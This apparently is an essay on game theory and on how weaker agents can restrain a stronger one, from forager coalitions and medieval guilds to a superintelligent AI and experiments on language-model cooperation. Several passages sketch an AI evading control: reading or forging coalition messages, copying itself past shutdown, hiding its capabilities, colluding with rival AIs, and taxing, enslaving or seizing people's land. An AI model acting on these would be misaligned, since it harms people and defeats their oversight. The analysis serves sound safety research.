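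These numbers are invented, but the comparison between columns does not depend on their exact values. Whether weaker agents can punish a stronger one depends as much on whether it has to fight them one at a time as on how strong it is.

People also have to be confident that others will turn up. If a is 2, 20 people punishing a target with a strength of 100 lose 1 each, but if only 10 come, they lose 4 each. Someone who expects a poor turnout will therefore stay at home, which makes a poor turnout more likely. The signals in Boyd and colleagues' model are meant to prevent this.

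A clever target would disrupt the signals. If 25 people are willing to act and 20 are needed, the target only has to bribe, frighten or mislead six of them. Spreading a rumour that the others have backed out could be even easier. Kings with treasuries have always been able to do some of this, and being able to read everyone's letters would make it easier.

### Paying someone else to punish

A group can set up a coalition in advance instead of gathering one each time. In pool punishment, people pay into a fund before anyone has broken a norm, and the fund pays for punishing those who do, as taxes pay for police and courts. Punishing the target with a strength of 100 took 20 people who were each willing to lose 1. A town of 200 could instead collect 0.1 from each person and pay 20 officers to do it.

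The fund also makes shirkers easier to find. As Dasgupta and Musolesi explain, punishing people who don't punish leads to an endless series, because somebody then has to punish those who let the shirkers off. When payment is due in advance, it is obvious who has not paid, even if nobody has broken the original norm. People seem to understand this. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites an experiment in which most participants preferred pool punishment when it would also punish those who didn't pay for it. The drawback is that the officers need wages even in weeks when nobody offends, while neighbours who punish offenders themselves bear a burden only when someone does.

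Delegating punishment to an authority also protects neighbours from revenge. Bone and colleagues add that delegation works better when people see the authority as legitimate, for instance when it is elected rather than chosen at random.

However, an enforcer that can defeat an agent with the strength of 100 people can probably dominate the town that pays it. Hobbes accepted this risk because he thought having no enforcer was worse. Most modern states try to reduce the risk by dividing power, as the US Constitution does.

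How a town pays its enforcers also matters. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* models punishers who keep part of what they take from offenders. This gives them a reason to punish, and cooperation survives even when fines are low and punishing is expensive. But real officers who keep part of the fines also have a reason to fine the innocent. If an officer keeps 5 coins from each false fine and a court detects one in four, the penalty has to be at least 20 coins to deter the abuse. The judges then need some reason to be honest, which according to Byrnes is mostly conviction.

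The last check is that enforcers depend on other people. If a government abuses everyone, taxpayers may stop paying and soldiers may refuse to shoot. An AI police force would weaken this check, because it would not need wages and might not be able to refuse an order. If it could refuse, the town would have to worry about which orders it refused.

### What changes when the target is an AI

The foragers' methods depend on human bodies being easy to kill with weapons. A spear or a poisoned arrow kills the strongest hunter as easily as the weakest, so a weapon that anyone can make greatly reduces the advantage of strength. The nearest equivalent against an AI system is shutting it down. That may be very easy while the system runs on one company's computers and an engineer can switch them off. If it has copied itself to other computers, shutting down nine copies out of ten may achieve little,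 because the tenth can make more.

Hobbes held that a weak man could kill a strong one by secret plotting. This is possible partly because people have to sleep and can't always be on guard. An AI system can watch its surroundings day and night, but it needs electricity, cooling and repairs, which people may be able to withhold.

A coalition has to share information that its target cannot see or change. Members of a camp can talk while the offender is out hunting. If people organise by email or phone, the AI may be able to read their messages, and it could forge a message from one member to another. They could still meet in person, but that would be slow and hard to coordinate across a large country. Speed is also a problem for central enforcers. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that punishment by individual agents may suit computer networks better than a central authority when dealings are very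 fast, or when the agents cannot agree on an authority they trust. But human members of such a network could hardly keep up with dealings that fast.

Finally, anyone who tried to dominate a camp was always outnumbered. An AI with enough computers could run more copies of itself than there are people in the coalition, and the copies would not need to persuade one another to take part. The target would then have the advantage of numbers in Boyd and colleagues' formula. People could offset this by recruiting AI systems of their own, provided those systems stayed on their side.

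Foragers seldom had to face a dominator at full strength, because they started mocking him when he first showed off. The table suggests why acting early helps. Even when being in a larger group is a great advantage, it takes two people to restrain a target with a strength of 1 and 20 to restrain one with a strength of 100. Early action is harder against an AI that hides how capable it is, or that behaves well until the coalition needed to stop it is larger than anyone can gather. But people who shut down every system that shows some independence would often punish one that had broken no norm.

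## Whether a stronger agent still needs the others

People who cannot punish an agent can still boycott or ostracise it, which requires no force. The deterrent is L, the future cooperation that an offender loses, so it works only on an agent that would be worse off alone. Farmers who need their neighbours' help at harvest time have to stay on good terms with them, but owning a combine harvester removes that need.

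### How an outside option weakens a boycott

Two players who help each other in the donation game earn 2 points each per round. A player who takes help without returning it earns 3 points once, and the other then refuses to deal with it again. Suppose the cheat can earn O points per round on its own from then on. If w is the chance of another round, staying honest is worth 2/(1 − w) in total, and cheating is worth 3 + wO/(1 − w). Honesty is at least as good when

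w ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − O)

| Points per round the cheat can earn alone (O) | Lowest w that keeps it honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 2 or more | None |

An agent that can earn 2 points alone gains nothing from the partnership, so it cheats however long the partnership could last. In the deterrence condition, the loss from cheating is L = w(2 − O)/(1 − w), where O is what the agent can earn alone. When w is 0.9, an agent that can earn nothing alone would lose 18 points by cheating. An agent that can earn 1.9 points alone would lose only 0.9, which is less than the 1 point it gains by cheating.

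An agent can become much more capable and still need its partners, because its ability may also make the partnership more productive. Its need for them depends on how much they add to what it could do alone. If it earns 10 per round alone and 30 with them, it still has 20 per round to lose.

### Rich and poor partners

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out how far partners can differ before cooperation becomes impossible. In their repeated public goods game, each player receives an income e every round and decides how much to contribute. Each player also has a productivity r, which multiplies that player's contributions before all n players share the result equally. The harshest response to a free rider is for everyone else to stop contributing for good. The researchers proved that if this threat can't sustain full cooperation, nothing can. It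 works only if, for every player,

w × B ≥ (1 − r/n) × e

where B is what the player receives each round from the others' contributions. The right-hand side is what the player saves by contributing nothing.

Suppose two players share an income of 100 tokens, and both have a productivity of 1.6. Each token a player contributes returns 0.8 to that player, so keeping it saves 0.2. If they have 50 tokens each, a free rider saves 10 and risks losing a partner's contribution worth 40, so w has to be at least 0.25. If one player has 75 tokens, that player saves 15 by free riding and risks losing a contribution worth only 20, so w has to be at least 0.75. A player with more than 80 of the 100 tokens always does better by free riding, because the partner's contribution is worth less than what the player saves.

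Some inequality can help cooperation when the players differ in productivity. A player with a productivity of 1.9 loses 0.05 on each token contributed, while one with 1.3 loses 0.35. Moving income from the less productive player to the more productive one therefore takes it from the player who has more reason to keep it. By the researchers' formula, cooperation between these two is easiest when the more productive player gets about 69% of the income.

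Hauser and colleagues tested this online by assigning 436 people, in pairs, to five treatments. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of taking place. The last column of the table applies the condition above to each treatment.

| Treatment | One player | The other player | Lowest w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 tokens, productivity 1.6 | 50 tokens, productivity 1.6 | 0.25 |
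| Unequal incomes | 75 tokens, productivity 1.6 | 25 tokens, productivity 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 tokens, productivity 1.9 | 50 tokens, productivity 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 tokens, productivity 1.9 | 25 tokens, productivity 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 tokens, productivity 1.9 | 75 tokens, productivity 1.3 | None |

People behaved much as the theory predicts. Pairs with aligned inequality produced the largest surplus, and both players gave everything in about 58% of rounds. Contributions were much lower under misaligned inequality. In about 12% of those rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had but only a third of what the richer one had.

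A highly capable agent would presumably have both high income and high productivity, as in the aligned treatment. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation remains possible until the more productive player has about 93% of the income, compared with 80% when both players' productivity is 1.6. The evidence for these limits comes from mathematics and simulations, since nobody in the experiment had more than three times a partner's income. The game also guarantees each player's income, so a rich player can refuse to contribute but can't take what the poor player has.

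### Why a ruler could afford to cheat one merchant

When there are only two players, each notices if the other withdraws, but a powerful trader in a large market may hardly notice losing one partner. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, use this to explain why medieval merchants formed guilds. A merchant abroad depended on the local ruler for protection, and the ruler could profit by withholding it or by seizing the merchant's goods. The merchant could threaten never to return, but *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later book chapter on the same model, shows that this threat was too weak because the ruler lost little when one merchant stayed away.

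Suppose that x merchants visiting a city each year produce trade worth 200x − x²/10 coins. Trade peaks at 100,000 coins with 1,000 merchants. The ruler taxes it at 10% and spends half of the tax on protection, which leaves him 5,000 coins a year. By leaving one merchant unprotected, he saves 5 coins. That merchant never comes back, but the other 999 still do, and yearly trade falls by only a tenth of a coin. If the ruler values all future years together at nine times the present one, the merchant's absence costs him less than 0.05 coins.

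The ruler may not be deterred if only a few of the cheated merchant's friends hear about it. If nine of them stay away too, he loses 4.5 coins, which is still less than the 5 he saved. A tenth friend would raise his loss to about 5.4 coins, making the cheating unprofitable, and if all 1,000 merchants stayed away he would lose 45,000. But the number needed grows with the market. With a million merchants who each brought as much trade as before, 334 would have to stay away to protect one. These figures are invented, but the model shows more generally that when the total value of trade is at its highest, the last merchant to arrive adds nothing to it.

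A boycott is hard to sustain once most merchants have left, because the city is short of goods and any merchant who comes is valuable. The ruler can offer such a merchant special terms, and the merchant can trust him because the ruler would now lose something by cheating. In this example, the ruler could win back up to 941 merchants this way. The boycott would then cost him only about 157 coins, and he could save 200 by cheating 40 merchants at once. The boycott therefore restrains him only if the merchants stop one another from going back.

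German merchants learned to do this through their dealings with Bruges. In 1280 most of the foreign merchants in the city moved to nearby Aardenburg because Bruges kept violating their privileges. Two years later Bruges made a new agreement, but in practice it respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards and ignored those of the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges had authority only over the merchants there, so it couldn't stop others from coming to trade during a boycott.

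The German towns then began to discipline one another. When they boycotted Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so they shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 they boycotted Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept its agreement. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne privileges to break the boycott. The penalty for doing so was permanent expulsion from the Hansa, the league of German towns. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled two years later.

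Many guilds elsewhere had exclusive rights to trade in their own towns, so a merchant who broke a boycott abroad could lose his living at home. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds didn't need this punishment because controlling who could join was enough. However a guild held its boycott together, one merchant staying away alone would still cost the ruler almost nothing.

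Rulers often encouraged foreign merchants to organise, which seems odd if guilds existed only to bargain with rulers. According to the chapter, they did so because merchants could trust a ruler they were able to punish, and so more merchants came. A powerful AI that wanted human partners might also help people organise, so that they could punish it and therefore trust it.

Without such an organisation, an AI that dealt with millions of people would be in the ruler's position. Each person's business would be worth almost nothing to it, so it could cheat people one at a time and offer good terms to anyone who broke a boycott. Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AIs legal rights treats humans as a single player and relies on courts to protect individuals. Where the courts are too weak to do this, people have to find another way to act together.

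### A superintelligence that nobody can punish

Medieval merchants could stay at home, where a foreign ruler could not easily reach them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligence so strong that people may have no such refuge. It wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson considers a series of cases, each of which leaves the humans in a weaker position than the last.

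He begins with humans who can still punish the AI, but will do so only if that is better for them than accepting the loss. Suppose the AI could steal zinc worth 10 to them. If recovering it and imposing a penalty would cost them 6, they would act, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If it would cost them 15, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals.

In the next case, the AI is immune to punishment but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory. It can keep them by taking only some of what they have, which Thompson calls skimming. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be its patience, meaning how much a unit of income next year is worth to it now. It skims if

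δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI skims if δ is at least 40/80, or 0.5. This is the same condition as in the donation game, with s as the outside option.

Thompson then considers the case without rivals, where people have nowhere else to go. If the AI takes everything, they lose the reason to produce more than they need, and its later income again falls to s. The condition for restraint is unchanged, but the AI now restrains itself to protect its future revenue. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure, lasting hold on a country benefits from its prosperity. Thompson expects the AI to take a regular tax, and perhaps to bind itself to a fixed rate so that people will invest more.

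He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived agent may still be impatient. If it could triple whatever it invested within a year, 60 units of zinc next year would be worth only 20 now, so its δ would be 0.33 and it would take everything. It might also fear that a rival or a newer AI would displace it before it could collect much tax.

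Restraint in this model can also be very bad for people. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. He calls this a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect anyone whose care cost more than their work was worth.

### Paying bandits in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans and no lasting interest in what they produce. He borrows the solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, often 70 or 80 strong, travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They usually had better guns than the villages they visited. A boycott was useless because villagers could not run away and the traders could take what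 they wanted.

The villagers protected themselves by keeping little worth looting. Suppose a caravan earns 4 by staying at home, 10 by trading with a village and 15 by looting one with full stores. Looting a village with almost nothing brings only 2, once the caravan has paid for the journey. Keeping the stores almost empty therefore prevents looting, but the caravan stays at home and both sides miss out on trade.

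Credit solved this problem. Traders paid in advance with goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, and villagers collected the ivory or rubber afterwards. The traders could not steal ivory that nobody had yet gathered, and the villagers soon used up much of what they had received. In the example, trade on credit is worth 10δ to the caravan, more than staying at home if δ is above 0.4. Villagers had a reason to deliver because traders might plunder them otherwise. The debt also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans.

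Leeson draws on reports by about twenty European travellers, one of whom described traders waiting months or years for repayment. He also reports that credit became common in the second half of the century, when traders wanted fewer slaves and more ivory, rubber and wax. The timing fits his explanation, since villagers could withhold rubber by leaving it in the forest but had no similar way to withhold people. He has less evidence for the earlier period because most of the travellers visited in the second half.

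Villages whose wealth was in slaves and cattle remained in danger. If cattle raise the value of looting from 2 to 7, trade on credit is better than looting only for caravans with a δ above 0.7, and less patient ones attack. Leeson found that such villages demanded tribute from traders before doing business. He interprets the tribute as a risk premium that peaceful caravans paid, which made up for some of the losses to violent ones.

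Thompson applies the same reasoning to AI. Humans threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI pays them in advance for anything more. If the AI is too impatient to pay in advance, it ignores them, because stealing so little isn't worth the effort. He regards this as the humans' weakest position, yet in his model they do better here than when a monopolist taxes them, because they are either paid the full price or left alone.

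He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But each case also assumes that the AI gains more from living, working humans than from having their resources to itself. The cattle show what can happen when the valuable thing already exists. People could refuse to mine zinc, but they could not hide the ground it lies in, or the farmland and sunlight an AI might want for solar panels.

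### When the land is worth more than the workers

In the example of the monopolist, the AI's income falls to 20 after it takes everything because people stop working. But suppose its own machines could use the seized mines and power stations to produce 70 a year. Seizing everything would then bring it 100 in the first year and 70 in each later year, compared with 60 every year from taxing people. No amount of patience would lead it to choose the tax. A patient AI would have more reason to seize everything, because it would value the extra 10 a year more highly. Patience protects people only while taxing them brings the AI more than its own machines could produce with the same resources.

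Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage, the principle by which the lawyer gains from paying an accountant to do her tax return even though she could do it faster herself. He suggests that the AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for zinc. Humans have less valuable alternatives, so the AI would leave the zinc to them.

Comparative advantage implies that there is some wage at which hiring people is worthwhile, but that wage may be tiny. Suppose a robot sorts 1,000 parcels an hour and a person sorts 10. If the robot's time is worth $5,000 an hour elsewhere, robot sorting costs $5 a parcel, and an employer would pay a person up to $50 an hour. If the robot's time is worth only $5 an hour, the most a person can earn is 5 cents an hour. Comparative advantage holds in both cases. The wage depends on how scarce robots are, and an AI that could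 build more of them would push the wage down.

Even if robots lowered the cost of producing food, people who live on low wages might not be able to afford to eat, because food also requires land and energy, which the AI would want too. If the AI would pay $10,000 a year for a plot that now feeds one person, food from that plot has to bring in at least as much, or the owner will do better by renting it to the AI. Landowners would become rich, provided the AI respected their ownership.

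Comparative advantage also doesn't protect owners from seizure. The theory shows that two sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it assumes that neither will take the other's property by force. Leeson's traders and villagers both had much to gain from exchange, but he argues that a trader who met little resistance would gain more by stealing. Colonists who wanted Native Americans' land likewise broke treaties to get it.

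Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could offer it something in return for stopping. This would work only if they had something it wanted and could not easily take, which is least likely when the AI has no use for human goods.

### Rivals that stop competing

Competition between strong agents can improve these terms. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they earned by not trading. But one traveller complained that people who dealt regularly with the coast had so much cloth that they refused to sell or asked for more than he could afford. They could insist on a good price because they had other buyers. People whom several AIs wanted to attract would be able to do the same.

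The AIs would have a reason to agree not to compete. Suppose two of them each rule 1,000 people and tax each person 60, for an income of 60,000 a year. One that cut its tax to 50 could attract the other's people and collect 100,000. The other would then cut its own tax, and competition might reduce both to 10,000 a year. Keeping to the agreement is better if

δ ≥ (100 − 60)/(100 − 10)

which is about 0.44. In the earlier example, an AI had to have a δ of at least 0.5 before it would skim instead of taking everything. An AI that patient would also be patient enough to collude. The quality that Thompson relies on to restrain each AI can therefore remove the competition that he relies on to protect people from it.

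More rivals would make collusion harder. With ten AIs of the same size, one that cut its tax could attract 10,000 people and collect 500,000, so the agreement would hold only if δ were at least 0.9. People would also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, and that people can move part of their production to its territory. They could take their skills and some of their machines, but not the mines and farmland.

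## Whether AI agents cooperate under reputation, gossip and sanctions

The calculations so far assume that the agent works out what it could lose. Researchers can test whether AI systems do this by having language models play games against one another, first with nothing to enforce cooperation and then with reputation, gossip or punishment.

### Play without enforcement

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in every possible combination. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The other games included a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who can then share the returns or keep them.

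In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both say $5, they get $5 each, but either could get $6 by saying $4 instead. Each player can keep gaining by undercutting the other in this way until both say $2.

Without enforcement, five of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

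In game theory, defecting is the best strategy in a single round of these games, and the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points. So the result shows that recent models can find the selfish move when told to play for themselves. It gives little evidence of how they would play for a user who asked them to be fair.

Other experiments link defection to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a public goods game in which players could pay to sanction one another. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), ordinary language models contributed 69–94% in that game, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated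 Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models were consistently less cooperative.

### More capable, less cooperative

In these experiments, "capable" means good at reasoning. No model was better able than its opponents to hide its moves, withstand a penalty or do without the others. The experiments therefore do not test the kind of superiority that worried Hobbes and Hume, and they do not show that AI becomes less cooperative as it becomes more capable in general.

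Models can also defect without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and it defected in both settings. They speculate that this may be because companies now train all their models partly on text from reasoning models.

Reasoning may even help agents cooperate when cooperation benefits them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models defected when cooperation could not benefit them and mostly cooperated when it could. Some ordinary chat models cooperated even in a game with a known last round, where a selfish player has no reason to. Part of these models' generosity may therefore have come from failing to notice the selfish option, which would make it unreliable.

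Self-interest doesn't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a task in which agents needed information from one another, had nothing to lose by sharing it, and were told to help. Several capable models still withheld information, although they gained nothing by it. To check that these models were not just confused, the researchers automated one side of the communication. Explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, while a small reward for sharing was enough to help those that had the skill but did not use it.

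A model that reasons well will not necessarily cooperate, even when it loses nothing by cooperating. Yadav and colleagues conclude that designers will have to build cooperation in deliberately. The results with small rewards are encouraging because they suggest that some of the failure to cooperate is easy to correct.

### Sanctions that have no effect

Peer punishment works on people partly because they anticipate it and adjust. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a public goods game where players see one another's contributions and can then pay to punish. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

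The models did not take revenge either. The amount of punishment a model received in one round had almost no connection with how much it gave out in the next. These models seem not to have treated a penalty as a reason to change anything, though one might expect punishment to work better on players that don't strike back. Human free riders often do strike back, which discourages punishers.

The deterrence condition leaves out this failure. A sanction, s, can be larger than the gain from free riding and still have no effect on an agent that does not connect the sanction with free riding. Part of the result may have a technical explanation, because the models wrote their punishment decisions as ordinary text and another program had to turn them into numbers. The reasoning models in Piedrahita and colleagues' study, by contrast, could evidently calculate but still contributed little in a game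 with sanctions.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms to their games, one at a time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they work as follows.

- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and both see what happened in the last three rounds. A player can expect five rounds in all. Two players who always cooperate get 10 points each, while one who defects at once gets 3 and then perhaps 1 in each of four further rounds, or 7 in total.
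- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the people that partner played against, so they can tell whether a refusal was justified.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator cooperates for both if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Nobody can then exploit a player who delegates.
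- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better move.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Once they accepted a contract, the game enforced it automatically.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column estimates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

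| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simple record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column supports the idea of binding selfish agents by making cooperation in their interest. Competition made behaviour worse without a mechanism but much better with one, because the models that cooperated sensibly under a mechanism also earned the most. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and almost never by conformity to a social norm. In terms of the deterrence condition, cooperation came from L, and m was close to zero.

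However, a contract can raise the total payoff and still leave the better bargainer with most of the increase. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

### Why reputation does worst

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among rational players. But universal defection is also stable under each of them, and the theory doesn't determine which outcome a group will reach.

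Under reputation, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. In a repeated game, a player who meets a defector can work things out with that partner, but under reputation everyone gets new partners who have seen the bad record, so a few defectors can undermine cooperation across the group.

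The models then misused the records. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, as one would hope, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An agent in such a population gains little from a good reputation, so it has little reason to protect one.

The payoffs fit this explanation. The two versions of Gemini did best overall in the study, but under both forms of reputation they earned the least of all six models. They were also the models that mostly avoided defecting in the first round. We would expect them to earn little if this early restraint made them easy to exploit and won them no better treatment later.

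The models did slightly worse with the fuller record, which should work better in theory, but the difference is small compared with the variation between games. Under reputation, they also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, whereas a calculating player would cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. People also tend to prefer simple rules for judging others.

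*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) shows that in games with several players, all the norms that keep cooperation stable require players to help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and to stop if even one member has a bad one. Current language models tend to judge too leniently for this strict rule and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

### How ALIGN uses gossip

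Zhu and colleagues had far more success with reputation, using a public gossip system called ALIGN. Their main test is a donation game in which agents never meet the same partner twice, so nobody can repay help directly. Each agent's only goal is to maximise its own long-term payoff.

If agent A refuses to help agent B, only those two know what happened. B then writes a message about A in its own words, chooses one of five tones, and sends it to everyone. When A later asks agent C for help, C reads the messages about A, compares them with its own experience, and considers how helping would affect what others say about C. After each encounter, agents also write themselves notes on how to do better.

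The researchers proved that gossip can sustain cooperation in this game if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. Without gossip, a selfish agent should always refuse to help. The researchers tested eight models, and the table shows how often each one helped in the version of the game with no fixed end.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
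| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Chat and reasoning models did about equally well with gossip, averaging 87% and 85%, but they differed in when they cooperated. Reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and they helped less when the researchers reduced the value of future rounds. They also criticised agents who refused to help, while chat models mostly made neutral comments about those agents.

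Zhu and colleagues tested whether the group could exclude a cheat by adding an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports accumulated, in effect ostracising it.

The researchers also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked accusations against their own experience and discounted those that did not fit. Being in the majority also helped them. Suppose ten agents, two of them colluders, each have one chance to help every other agent. Each honest agent would receive seven true favourable reports and two false accusations, while each colluder would receive eight true accusations and one false recommendation. A simple majority of reports would be right about all ten, but not if the liars outnumbered the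 rest.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents knew in advance which number meant "good". Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. This may explain part of the gap between ALIGN and CoopEval, because a message can condemn a refusal as well as report it, while CoopEval's players saw lists of past moves and had to judge them for themselves.

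Agents in ALIGN also valued the next round at 99% of the present one, whereas CoopEval gave an 80% chance of another round and mixed different models together. ALIGN's high scores come from short games, in which each agent made only four decisions about whether to help. Cooperation may still break down in longer games, as it did in the simulated groups with private opinions when mistakes accumulated.

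### RepuNet and its altruists

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which agents can choose their partners. After each encounter, an agent describes the other agent's reputation in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay in contact. It may also gossip.

The researchers ran 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, through a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined the scheme or invested successfully in the last five rounds.

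| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip made little difference in RepuNet, presumably because agents could learn about one another directly. It was essential in ALIGN, where no agent met the same partner twice. RepuNet's agents also passed on less criticism than people do. About 90% of their gossip in the energy-saving game was positive.

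Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruists. Some of its 20 agents began with a preference for the common good and others with a preference for their own gain. This matters because reputation can help existing cooperators find one another and outscore defectors. In RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If 5 of the 20 agents cooperate and everyone meets at random, a cooperator averages about 0.6 points and a defector about 2.1. If the cooperators use reputation to find one another and cut off the rest, they average 3 and the defectors average 1.

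If no agents cooperated at the start, there would be no cooperators for others to find. But the altruists couldn't sustain cooperation by themselves, since it collapsed when the same kinds of agents had no reputations. RepuNet is therefore good evidence that reputation can protect and spread existing cooperation. It is weaker evidence that reputation can create cooperation among purely selfish agents, and ALIGN supports that claim better.

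### Agents that infer motives

Greater ability could also make cooperation easier by helping agents understand one another. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that tries to infer why others act as they do. It is a mathematical model rather than a language model. It values its own payoff in full and weights each other player's payoff by the probability that the player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

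Suppose Bob, one of these agents, can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. He starts out 50% sure that she is like him, and thinks there is a 25% chance she is selfish and a 25% chance she is an unconditional altruist. Helping is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points to him, so he helps. He would stop if his probability that she is like him fell below one third, which is again c/b.

Suppose instead that Alice has the first chance to help, and refuses. If agents do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, Bob's confidence that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator like him falls to about 9%, and he will not help her. But if Bob had refused to help her just before, perhaps by mistake, a Bayesian Reciprocator in her position would have refused too. His confidence that she is one is then about 66%, and he helps. Because he considers what she believed about him, he can tell a justified refusal from a selfish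 one. Image scoring would have lowered her score in both cases.

In simulations where successful types spread, these agents cooperated in a wider range of games than tit-for-tat and similar fixed strategies, and kept cooperating when errors were more frequent. They cooperated even when every encounter had different payoffs and choices. The approach also works for one-off encounters that others observe.

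The result counts against the idea that intelligence itself undermines cooperation, but the Bayesian Reciprocator is designed to care about others like it as well as to understand other minds. Its selfish rivals in the simulations always took the best immediate payoff, so they never behaved well for a while to look trustworthy. A selfish agent that understood other minds equally well could do that. An AI that cared only about agents it recognised as its own type would treat people well only if it counted them as that type.

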